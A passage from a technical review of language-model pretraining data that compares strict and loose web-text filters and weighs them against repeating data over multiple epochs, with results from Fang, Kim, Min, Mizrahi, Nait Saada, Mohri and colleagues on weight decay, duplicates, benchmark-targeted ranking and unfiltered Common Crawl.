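| U/N, at 2.5 | Falls slightly | The best number stays between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| D/N, at 20 | Falls slightly | The excess loss from repeating part of the corpus is a third lower at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million |

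The slight falls occur because embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model. All three results are for Common Crawl text. On GitHub code, with U/N held at 2.5, the best number of epochs was lower and fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

Two earlier findings fit this pattern and do not contradict each other. Xue and colleagues, who used the same U for every model size, reported in 2023 that repetition harms larger models more. Muennighoff and colleagues found four epochs nearly harmless for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, four epochs give a z of about 0.6 regardless of model size.

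A developer who trains a larger model on the same filtered crawl is holding U constant. This will often happen because Common Crawl does not grow in proportion to the model, and a filter that was strict enough for the last model may be too strict for the next. The fixed U also affects how to test a filter with a small model. Training a small model on the full filtered corpus for one epoch does not show how much a large model will lose by training on it for six. To get the same z in the small experiment, the developer has to shrink the corpus in proportion to the model and keep the number of epochs the same.

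When the number of unique tokens, U, is fixed, extra compute eventually stops helping. The fit by Chai and Xiong puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for 1 billion. Up to that point, compute is best used to increase model size and epochs together. Beyond it, within the range they tested, both a larger model and more epochs raise the loss. Lovelace and colleagues find further gains from much larger models trained for only two or three epochs, at fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, which Chai and Xiong's main experiment did not cover.

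### What better training recipes recover

All these limits depend on how the developer trains the model. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of DCLM text with unlimited compute. With standard settings, more epochs and more parameters both stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay together for each model size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as models grew, following a curve that levels off at 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 under standard settings.

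The second technique is ensembling, or training several models independently on the same data and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that the curve predicts for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation is that different models learn different features of the same text. Combining larger models with larger ensembles lowers the estimated limit on loss to 3.17.

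Kim and colleagues convert these losses into equivalent amounts of data. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as many unique tokens to match the limit for a single well-tuned model, and 5.17 times as many to match the limit for ensembles. Both limits are extrapolations to unlimited size. To match the best models they trained, the standard recipe would need 2.09 times the data for a single model and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can be trained to keep most of the benefit. The researchers had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

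They repeated the measurements with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and found similar gains. Their fitted curves imply that the gains continue at larger scales, but that is a long extrapolation. Their largest model had seven parameters per unique token at the 200-million-token scale, while the trillion-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline would have about one for every four unique tokens. That model would overfit less, so stronger weight decay should help it less.

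Batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, also affects how many times data can usefully be repeated. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The best batch size was 64 sequences, while published recipes for models of this size use 512 to 2,048. Smaller batches make each update noisier, which Min suggests makes it harder for the model to memorise details. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss, 3.124, after 8 epochs with batches of 512, but kept improving for 20 epochs with batches of 64, reaching 2.977. For the smallest model, the best number of epochs rose from 40 to 112.

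Three further changes moved these numbers to 32 and 240. Min cut the documents into new training sequences on every epoch, used one embedding table for both the model's input and output, and applied weight decay to that table. The largest model's loss fell only a little further, from 2.977 to 2.946. So even when the loss reaches its minimum late, it may have fallen very little over the last dozen epochs.

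Even so, Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model did best after 32 epochs, while Chai and Xiong's models of 1 and 2 billion parameters, also trained on 1 billion unique tokens, did best after about four. The corpus and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into updates) differed too, so batch size and weight decay may not explain the whole gap. But an epoch limit measured with one recipe clearly does not apply to another. Better recipes also help strict filters more than loose ones, because a loosely filtered run that uses each page only once has much less overfitting to prevent.

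The main drawback of small batches is that training takes longer. Each update has to wait for the one before it, so a developer cannot make up the time simply by adding processors. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, and estimated that reaching nearly the best possible loss would take about 214 epochs and 22.6 years on 6,144 NVIDIA H100 processors. When training time is limited, the best batch size is larger and the model benefits less from repeated data. Even then, using more processors does not always help. Given enough time for 32,000 updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with a small batch on 16 processors than with a large one on 64.

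### Pages that repeat each other's meaning

Removing exact and near-exact copies from a web corpus still leaves many pages that make the same points in different words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that such pages act more like repeats as models become more capable.

Their first evidence comes from gradients, the directions in which training on each document would push the model's parameters. If two documents have similar gradients, the model learns little from the second that it didn't learn from the first. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu and made altered copies, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, the gradients depended mainly on surface features such as the language, and a translation's gradient could be no closer to the original's than an unrelated English page's was. In stronger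 models, the gradients of originals and translations were more similar.

A simple model gives an idea of what this could do to a corpus. Suppose a run reads n documents that express K distinct meanings, and let ρ be the share of each document's training signal that comes from its meaning and not its wording. The run then learns about as much as it would from

n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. However large n becomes, this number cannot exceed K/ρ. If ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the ceiling falls from ten documents per meaning to two. A more capable model could thus run short of new material in a corpus that still had plenty to teach a weaker one.

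Large corpora also contain more close matches than you would expect from small samples. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million FineWeb-Edu documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. Similarity rose slowly and predictably with the number of documents in small samples, but much faster in samples of more than about 10 million.

They did not measure how much loss these near-duplicates cause. Models small enough for their training experiments do not recognise such duplicates reliably, so they used exact repeats as a worst case. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models lost little even with a small pool, but the losses grew with model size. The rule for z also predicts this, because the pool stayed the same while the model and the run grew, so the result adds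 little evidence about meaning itself.

Near-duplicates in meaning probably count as partial repeats for a capable model, but nobody has yet measured the fraction. If it is substantial, counting tokens overestimates U for both loosely and strictly filtered corpora. The problem may be worse for synthetic text. Kazdan and colleagues found that similarity began to rise sharply in a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents at about a tenth of the corpus size at which it did in FineWeb-Edu.

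## Ten passes over strict data against one pass over loose data

A repeated token can be much less useful than a fresh token of the same quality and still be more useful than a fresh token from a poorer page. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang and colleagues tested whether higher quality makes up for repetition. They compared models trained for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline with models trained for one epoch on RefinedWeb, the looser dataset whose top 10% of documents make up DCLM-Baseline. Both models in each pair trained on the same number of tokens and used the same compute. The strict data produced the better model, but only with more weight decay than usual.

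### The largest comparison

The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens, the conventional 20 tokens per parameter. A ten-epoch run therefore used 25.2 billion unique tokens, or two per parameter. The table shows average scores on the 22 DCLM tasks, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Epochs of DCLM-Baseline | Default weight decay (0.0316) | Doubled | Tripled |
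|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the default weight decay, going from one epoch of the strict data to ten lowers the score by 0.061. Doubling the weight decay recovers a little over half of that, raising the ten-epoch score from 0.489 to 0.523. The score for one epoch of RefinedWeb lies between those two figures (Fang and colleagues plot it but don't print the number), so ten epochs of the strict data beat it only with the doubled weight decay. The comparison is fair to RefinedWeb because the default weight decay was the best setting for a single epoch of it. At five epochs, the strict data win even with the default.

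The strict data had a larger lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. It also gave better results at smaller compute budgets, again at 20 tokens per parameter.

The trillion-parameter example needs 5.3 passes over DCLM-Baseline. In the table, the result for five passes with doubled weight decay is only 0.011 worse than for a single pass. This is compatible with the earlier estimate that 5.3 passes might be worth only 12 trillion fresh tokens, because that estimate refers to fresh tokens of DCLM-Baseline's quality. A developer who loosens the filter gets fresh tokens of RefinedWeb's quality.

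### How much weight decay to use

Fang and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of epochs, which gives a factor of 2.2 for five epochs and 3.2 for ten. The five-epoch results fit well, but at ten epochs doubling the weight decay worked better than tripling it, so the rule may give too high a value when data is repeated many times. With only three settings tested, the best value is uncertain.

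A rule based on epochs alone also conflicts with results from much smaller corpora. Kim and colleagues found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters needed a weight decay of 3.2 for eight epochs, while one with 300 million parameters needed only 1.6 for sixteen. The square-root rule would give the smaller model the higher weight decay because it trained for more epochs. The rule doesn't account for the larger model having more parameters for the same text.

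That ratio doesn't fully explain how much weight decay a model needs either. In the sweeps for *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), more repetition again required more weight decay, but the increase was larger for a 30-million-parameter model than for a 370-million-parameter one at matched epochs and tokens per parameter. The square-root rule is therefore a reasonable starting point, but developers still have to tune weight decay for each model.

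### Why longer training helps the strict data

Fang and colleagues used smaller models, of about 1 and 3 billion parameters, to find how much repetition erases the advantage of strict data. They fixed the training tokens for each model at half to five times the conventional amount. They then reduced the unique tokens, which increased the number of epochs, until repeated DCLM-Baseline did no better than one epoch of RefinedWeb.

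The strict data could usefully be repeated for more epochs in runs with more tokens per parameter. Doubling the model's size without adding tokens reduced the number of useful epochs. Increasing model size and tokens together did not consistently change that number.

Chai and Xiong's rule for excess loss predicts this pattern. A run of 10 tokens per parameter over ten epochs has only one unique token per parameter, and the rule gives an excess loss of 0.21 bits per byte. The excess falls to 0.10 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.018 at 100, so better text has a much smaller penalty for repetition to outweigh in the longest run. The absolute figures are probably too high for a tuned model, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

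This favours strict filters for the small, heavily trained models that many developers now release, as long as there is enough text. But training a small model for longer also has diminishing returns, so a developer wouldn't choose a high ratio of training tokens to parameters just to make repetition safer.

### Better datasets are not more repeatable

Fang and colleagues tested whether higher-quality data stays useful for more passes, and found that the benefit of further passes faded at about the same rate for C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline. They trained each 1-billion-parameter model on 28 billion unique tokens from one of these datasets, for up to 560 billion training tokens, or twenty epochs, and measured perplexity on held-out C4 text.

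On the 22 tasks, the point of diminishing returns was harder to see, but again there was no sign that the better datasets could be repeated more times before reaching it. Their scores started higher, and in these long runs, several passes over a better dataset gave higher task scores than training on a worse dataset without repetition.

The size of the corpus seems to matter more than its quality. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model for up to 100 epochs on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens of DCLM text and found that repetition was more effective on the larger sets.

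Chai and Xiong found that the effect of repetition also differs across domains. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), they replaced fresh text with repeated text from the same domain while keeping the total fixed. Loss rose noticeably for code, medical text and Wikipedia.

### More copies of the best documents

Training for ten epochs repeats the worst document that passed the filter as often as the best one. Fang and colleagues instead tried choosing how many copies of each document to include. DCLM-Baseline already contains many exact and near-exact copies, so they first checked whether those copies help.

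The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens drawn from the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. A random sample this small contains few duplicates. One alternative to random sampling kept or dropped each group of duplicates as a whole, which preserves the repetition found in the full corpus. Another removed duplicates from the whole corpus before sampling.

| Method | 22-task average | MMLU |
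|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of duplicates | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Scores are out of 100, and random guessing on MMLU gives about 25. Keeping the corpus's own repetition gave by far the worst results. But using a single copy of each document that had many duplicates gave the highest task average, so these documents were good. Random sampling is more likely to pick them because they occur more often in the corpus, which may be why it did better than sampling after deduplication.

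The size of that last gap depends partly on the deduplication method. With another group's deduplicated version of the same corpus, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.6 on the tasks, only 0.8 below the random sample. It was still far behind on MMLU, at 29.4, but at 12 billion parameters the MMLU gap was only 1.5 points (56.8 against 58.3). The number of duplicates is a useful but weak sign of quality.

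Fang and colleagues combined it with the fastText score by giving each document the worse of its two ranks, then used a function to turn that rank into a number of copies. A flat function gives every document above a threshold the same number of copies, while a linear one gives fewer copies as quality falls. The linear function's slope sets how many times the best document appears before the worst one appears at all.

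The program does not have to delete duplicates first. Suppose a document occurs c times in the corpus and should appear t times in the training set. At each occurrence, the program makes t attempts to add a copy, each succeeding with probability 1/c, so the expected number of copies is t.

| Method, using the combined rank | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best documents, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |
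| Up to four copies, more for better documents | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Best documents, four copies each | 44.6 | 38.5 |

Repetition did not help here because there was no shortage of good data. A developer can select 138 billion tokens of excellent documents from the 3.8 trillion available and train on each document once.

In a second test, Fang and colleagues made text scarce by cutting DCLM-Baseline to 280 billion tokens, keeping groups of duplicates together. They again built training sets of 138 billion tokens, but selected documents by fastText score alone, because selecting by duplicate count would have left too few distinct documents.

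| Method, starting from 280 billion tokens | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the corpus's own repetition | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| As many different documents as possible, about three copies each | 40.4 | 28.3 |
| Best documents, five copies each | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| Up to five copies, more for better documents | 41.2 | 30.4 |

The linear function did best, and Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of copy counts matters more when data are scarce. The total gain was 7.1 points, compared with 1.7 in the first test. But 6.3 of the 7.1 points came from evening out the copies, which the random sample in the first test had mostly done already. Giving better documents extra copies added the remaining 0.8.

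A better classifier might increase that gain. A filter only has to separate good documents from bad ones, but setting copy counts requires a reliable ranking of the good ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight language model, tests the DCLM classifier and the company's own against a reference ranking of about 100 documents. The rank correlation was 0.017, practically none, for the DCLM classifier and 0.878 for the company's. Another of Reflection's models produced the reference ranking, so the test probably favors the company's classifier. Still, when the company used each classifier to set copy counts in training runs, the runs using the DCLM classifier needed about 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general web text.

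### Repetition hidden in the full corpus

The duplicates also affect how far the ten-epoch result extends to larger runs. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of documents were near-duplicates in a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of the pool. The share rose to 83% with 20 times as many archive files. The scarce-data test is consistent with this. Filling 138 billion tokens took about three copies of each document, which implies that the 280 billion tokens contain about 46 billion distinct ones.

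If 83% of the full 3.8 trillion tokens were also duplicates, about 0.65 trillion distinct tokens would remain. A 20-trillion-token run would then read each distinct document about 31 times on average, instead of 5.3 times. This may do less harm than 31 exact repeats would, because near-duplicates are not identical and better documents tend to have more near-duplicates. But the ten-epoch experiments used random samples with few duplicates, so ten passes over the whole corpus would involve far more repetition than they tested. RefinedWeb has the same problem to a lesser degree.

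Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates first and then adding copies deliberately. *Olmo 3* took this approach, citing the finding about duplicate counts. It reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, then divided the text into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each to repeat mainly the best documents.

Reflection AI also divided the English web text for Beam into 20 quality levels. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active on each token, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its researchers first varied how many levels to keep, repeating the retained text equally to fill the budget. They shrank each source in proportion to the training tokens, so that the small tests repeated text about as often as the final run would. The top three levels worked best for the smallest models, and the top six for the largest ones tested. The researchers kept nine for the final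 run because it was much longer than any of the tests.

Within those nine levels, Reflection gave better documents more copies, up to about two, with an average of about 1.5. This was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than repeating every level equally. Setting copy counts by quality therefore still helps in a current large run, but Reflection used a much looser filter and much less repetition than training for ten epochs on the top tenth of the data.

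### When text is much scarcer than compute

When data are much scarcer than compute, Fang and colleagues expect a couple of passes over the loose dataset, RefinedWeb, to beat many passes over the strict one, DCLM-Baseline. Their main experiment compares ten passes over the strict data with one pass over the loose data, so it stops just before the loose data would repeat. Training the same model for four times as long would take 40 passes over the strict data or four over the loose data.

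At that length, the 12.6-billion-parameter model would have 80 training tokens per parameter. The quantity that determines the excess loss, (R − 1)N/U, would be 19.5 for the strict data and 0.15 for the loose data. It was 4.5 in the original ten-epoch run. Because the corpus is fixed, the extra tokens in the longer run are all repeats, so the earlier advantage of longer training disappears. More weight decay would help, but no run in the study shows whether it would help enough.

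The real datasets are closer in size than ten to one. RefinedWeb's 24 trillion tokens are about 6.3 times the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline, so one pass over the loose data uses as many training tokens as about 6.3 passes over the strict data. The ratio of unique tokens is probably higher, because DCLM-Baseline contains more duplicates.

A very small corpus reaches the limit sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), when the top 1% of documents supplied only 26 million tokens, loosening the filter consistently beat repeating those documents. With larger pools that needed little repetition, the quality levels gave nearly the same results.

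Developers can also look for a filter that keeps more text of similar quality. *Nemotron-CC* (2025) describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens that matches DCLM on MMLU in a one-trillion-token run but contains four times as many unique real tokens. A stricter subset scores 5.6 points higher than DCLM in the same test. However, the paper's 15-trillion-token run drew 7.2 trillion tokens from the full collection instead of the stricter subset, which is little more than one pass.

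Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could remove knowledge or abilities that their benchmarks don't measure, and that code and mathematics may behave differently from web text. Their largest run was also far smaller than those used for leading models. Mohri and colleagues later found that completely unfiltered text eventually outperforms filtered text, in experiments where models trained for much longer relative to the available data.

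## Larger models do best with looser filters even without repetition

The argument against strict filters has so far depended on repeated data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues at Apple compared filters using enough text that no model had to train on the same page twice. The best filter still became looser as compute grew.

### Ranking pages by their resemblance to test questions

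Their filter, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), ranks web pages directly by their similarity to benchmark questions. These questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, not from the test sets later used to grade the models. Without BETR, developers usually pick a classifier's examples of good text by intuition, train models, look at the benchmark scores and adjust.

The program computes embeddings for a sample of 10 million web documents and for more than 14,000 benchmark questions joined to their answers. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so a page about volcanoes can score well by closely matching a single geology question. Averaging over many questions gave worse models (58.2 against 62.2 on the average benchmark score). To reach the top 10%, a document must be among the roughly 200 closest matches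 to some question. Finally, a fastText classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of the sample and scores the whole pool.

In the main experiments, Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at a set of ten standard benchmarks that they call Core, which includes MMLU. On the DCLM version of RefinedWeb, models trained on the top 10% of documents by BETR score reached a given Core average with 55% of the compute needed by models trained on data selected with the DCLM classifier.

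### How the best retention rate changes with compute

To find the best rate, they built four training sets from the 6.3 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC by keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%. On each set they trained 53 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion training tokens. The strictest filter left about 190 billion tokens, so even the longest run did not use them all.

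Mizrahi and colleagues then fitted curves to the results and compared the four rates at the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, which was 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. Keeping 3% of the pool gives the best Core average below about 10^21 operations, keeping 10% is best around 10^22, and keeping 30% is best beyond 10^23. Keeping the whole pool is not best at any of these budgets. The switches are gradual. When they refitted the curves to random resamples of their runs, the best rate near a switch varied between resamples.

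A power law summarises the trend:

F = 4 × 10^−5 · C^0.25

F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute in operations. Doubling the share of text worth keeping therefore takes 16 times the compute. On a second pool, the DCLM version of RefinedWeb, the best rate also rose, but more slowly, as 6 × 10^−3 · C^0.14. The two formulas give these rates:

| Training compute (operations) | Nemotron-CC | RefinedWeb, DCLM version |
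|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 5% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 14% |

The largest run in the experiment took about 6 × 10^21 operations, so the bottom rows are extrapolations. They include the win for the 30% filter, which is predicted at more than ten times the compute of any model trained for the comparison. The formulas give very different results for the trillion-parameter example, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The Nemotron-CC formula passes 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, which would mean keeping all the data, while the RefinedWeb formula gives 27%. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a power law may be the wrong shape near 100%.

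One likely reason for the disagreement is that Nemotron-CC is a better pool than RefinedWeb. Without further filtering, a model of about 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens averages 59.5 on Core with Nemotron-CC and 56.0 with RefinedWeb. The extra pages a loose filter keeps are therefore better too. Both pools had already been filtered. Keeping 100% of RefinedWeb still discards about nine tenths of the raw crawl, so these results don't show whether a developer should train on completely unfiltered text.

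Some hidden repetition may also remain. Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, including a model's rewrites of the best documents in five styles. A strict filter could easily keep several versions of the same page, which a capable model might treat as partial repeats. The best rate also rises on RefinedWeb, which has no such rewrites but does have many near-duplicates. Exact repetition can't explain the trend on either pool.

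### Model size matters more than training length

Mizrahi and colleagues attribute the trend to model size, arguing that small models need carefully selected text while large ones can learn from text that is noisier but more varied. They did not test this mechanism, although Mohri and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason to expect it. The comparison above can't separate the effect of model size from that of training length, because both increase when compute is split optimally between them.

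A further comparison in the appendix does separate them, by fixing the model at 6.6 billion parameters on Nemotron-CC. The best rate then rises only as D^0.13 as training gets longer. The 10% filter overtakes the 3% filter, but the 30% filter does not lead at any budget below 10^24 operations, which for this model is about 25 trillion tokens, or 3,800 per parameter.

These exponents allow a rough estimate of how much model size and training tokens each contribute. Suppose the best rate is proportional to N^a · D^b. With a constant number of tokens per parameter, N and D both grow as C^0.5, so a + b must be 0.5 to match the C^0.25 rule. The fixed-size runs give b = 0.13, which leaves a = 0.37. By this estimate, a model with ten times the parameters should keep about 2.3 times as much of the pool, while one trained on ten times the tokens should keep only 1.35 times as much. The estimate comes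 from one pool and assumes that the two effects multiply.

Longer training somewhat weakens the case for a strict filter. On RefinedWeb, training on BETR's top 10% beat training on the whole pool by 6.3 points on Core after 140 billion tokens (62.3 against 56.0) and by 3.2 points after 1.4 trillion (66.5 against 63.3). The top 10% holds about 2.4 trillion tokens, so the longer run did not need to repeat data. The gap may have narrowed partly simply because high scores are harder to raise.

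A strict filter remains a good choice for a small model trained on many tokens until the fresh text runs out. That happens quickly, since the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens. Mizrahi and colleagues list their assumption of unlimited data as a limitation. But small models also lose little from repetition. If a 6.6-billion-parameter model read those 630 billion tokens ten times, Chai and Xiong's rule would predict an excess loss of only about 0.002 bits per byte, though that run would be three times longer, relative to model size, than any they measured. A looser filter suits large models better because they get more out of mediocre pages and also lose more from rereading good ones.

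It is still unsettled how general the trend is. In *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found no clear trend in the best strictness as compute grew, and objected that the BETR result depends on extrapolation. However, their evidence covers small budgets. The largest training set-up they list, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, takes about 9 × 10^20 operations, and keeping 3% of the data is still best at that budget on the BETR curves.

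The effect of a stricter filter also depends on the ranking method, as it did for CLIP. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), a stricter cut lowered accuracy by 0.5 points when BETR ranked the documents. With the paper's own ranking, which uses the neurons that a text activates in a model, keeping the top 5% of documents instead of the top 20% raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62.3%.

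### What a quality score measures

Nait Saada and colleagues studied the more common kind of filter, a classifier trained, like DCLM's, using a small set of trusted documents. Developers often assume that such a filter selects web pages resembling the trusted set. If so, a model trained on those pages should predict the trusted set better.

To test this, they trained models of 350 million parameters on filtered versions of RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, without repeating any text. They tried several trusted sets, including the two sources behind the DCLM classifier. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But as the filter got stricter, the loss on the trusted set usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the trusted sets, OpenOrca (answers generated by GPT models) and KnowledgePile (scientific blogs and papers),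 models trained with the strictest filters predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained with no filter.

The explanation lies in how a classifier scores a document. Let p_HQ be the probability of a document in the trusted set and p_LQ its probability in the web corpus. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score

s = p_HQ/(p_HQ + p_LQ)

which depends only on the ratio p_HQ/p_LQ. A page can therefore score highly because it is unusual on the web, even if it is not typical of the trusted set. Suppose one kind of page is ten times as common as another in the trusted set, but twenty times as common on the web. The classifier will rank it lower.

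The filter thus favours one part of the trusted set over the rest. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top group and sharply raised it on the bottom group. The top group was also closest to the ARC-Easy questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on that group improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning on all of KnowledgePile did not.

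This selection can improve on the trusted data. An OpenOrca classifier kept the top 20% of the web corpus, which gave a trusted set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%. A second classifier was then trained to recognise the set, and a model trained on only the top 1% by its score reached 53.8%.

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of quality, called data-conditioning. Text A is better conditioned than text B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained for equally long on B itself. By this test, clean text is mostly better than text containing documents with shuffled tokens. But the test does not consistently favor documents with higher classifier scores. Documents with middling scores came out ahead of both the top 5% and the bottom 30%. The researchers conclude that the score mainly reflects how well text suits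 the benchmarks, and may amount largely to similarity of style or subject. They recommend using filters to remove bad text rather than to isolate a tiny best subset, and titled the 2026 version of their paper *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

A document's style can affect its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia articles would reverse the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7% of them. The OpenOrca classifier gives higher scores to short documents because OpenOrca's own texts are short.

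### Benchmarks and loss can favour different filters

If a filter mainly selects text that suits certain tests, the choice of tests affects which filter looks best. The BETR experiments show this with models of about 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from RefinedWeb. Every filter in the table keeps the top 10%.

| Filter | Ten Core benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
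| None | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the other 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

BETR aimed at Core scores best on the ten benchmarks it targets. On the other 39 it does no better than using the whole pool, and on the symbolic problems among them it does worse (20.8 against 22.5). Mizrahi and colleagues compared the four retention rates only for BETR aimed at Core and tested on Core, which probably favours strict filters. On tests that the filter does not target, looser rates might do better at smaller budgets.

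Validation loss avoids the bias toward a few tests, but the result depends on which text the developer picks. To compare filters, the developer has to test all the models on the same text, because a filter that keeps easy, predictable pages will produce a low loss on held-out text from its own training set, whatever the model has learned.

Nait Saada and colleagues compared a classifier with importance sampling, which is designed to reproduce the mix of text in the trusted set. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, importance sampling gave the lower loss on OpenOrca, but the classifier gave the higher benchmark score. When ARC-Easy itself was the trusted set, lower loss came with higher accuracy.

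Loss on general web text can be a poor guide to how well a model does on difficult tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on FineWeb and by their scores on six difficult benchmarks, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Those models came from different families and were post-trained differently, so the correlation may well be higher among models that differ only in their filter.

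A developer who wants high scores on school-style questions will therefore tend to choose a stricter filter than one who wants to predict a broad range of text. Mohri and colleagues judge filters mainly by average loss on the text collections C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (which is synthetic). They prefer loss because it varies more smoothly than benchmark scores, but unfiltered text may overtake filtered text sooner on loss than on the benchmarks that filters are usually designed to improve.

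## Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

None of the language-model comparisons so far included the raw crawl, since even RefinedWeb is filtered. Mohri and colleagues trained models on unfiltered Common Crawl, and it eventually worked better than every filter they tried. The title of their paper refers to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. They suspect that simple methods that benefit more from extra compute will replace filters designed by people, which work well at small scale.

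### The lowest loss a dataset allows

Most comparisons of filters fix the compute and ask which dataset gives the best model. Mohri and colleagues ask how low the loss can go on a given dataset if compute is no object. For a dataset S, this is

L*(S) = the minimum over N and D of L(S, N, D)

where L(S, N, D) is the loss of a model with N parameters after it has trained on D tokens from S, repeats included. By this measure, a filter improves a dataset only if it lowers L*. Nobody can search over unlimited compute, so they increased N and D over several orders of magnitude until the loss levelled off or their compute ran out.

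Making many passes over all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool was out of reach. Instead, they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and ran each filter on the sample, so that the filtered and unfiltered sets kept the same relative sizes as in the full crawl. The main comparison used the smallest sample:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
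| Common-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English rule | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The study used models of 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, with a separate run for each training length. All three text collections used to measure loss are clean English, while 72% of the pool's tokens fail the English rule. If the choice of test text favours either side, it probably favours the filters.

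Models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower final loss when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered sets. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from the 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, and the loss showed no sign of levelling off as models grew. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, unfiltered text still gave a higher loss than the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the pool, and seemed unlikely to catch up.

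Among the larger models, the crossing point came earlier as model size increased. When Mohri and colleagues plotted the best loss for each amount of compute, the unfiltered pool moved from last place to first as compute increased. At every budget, at least two datasets did better than the one filtered with the repetition rule.

They also tested the models on three sets of easy questions about science, physical common sense and social situations. The scores were much noisier than the losses but followed roughly the same pattern. This partly answers the worry that unfiltered text is better only on loss, though models this small can't show what would happen on harder tests such as MMLU.

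### Random strings and shuffled words

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. For the first, they invented 10,000 words, each made of three to eight random letters, and strung them together in random order. For the second, they took new Common Crawl documents and shuffled the words in each one. A shuffled document is hard to read but still shows which words occur together. For example, a shuffled page about France still contains both "France" and "Paris".

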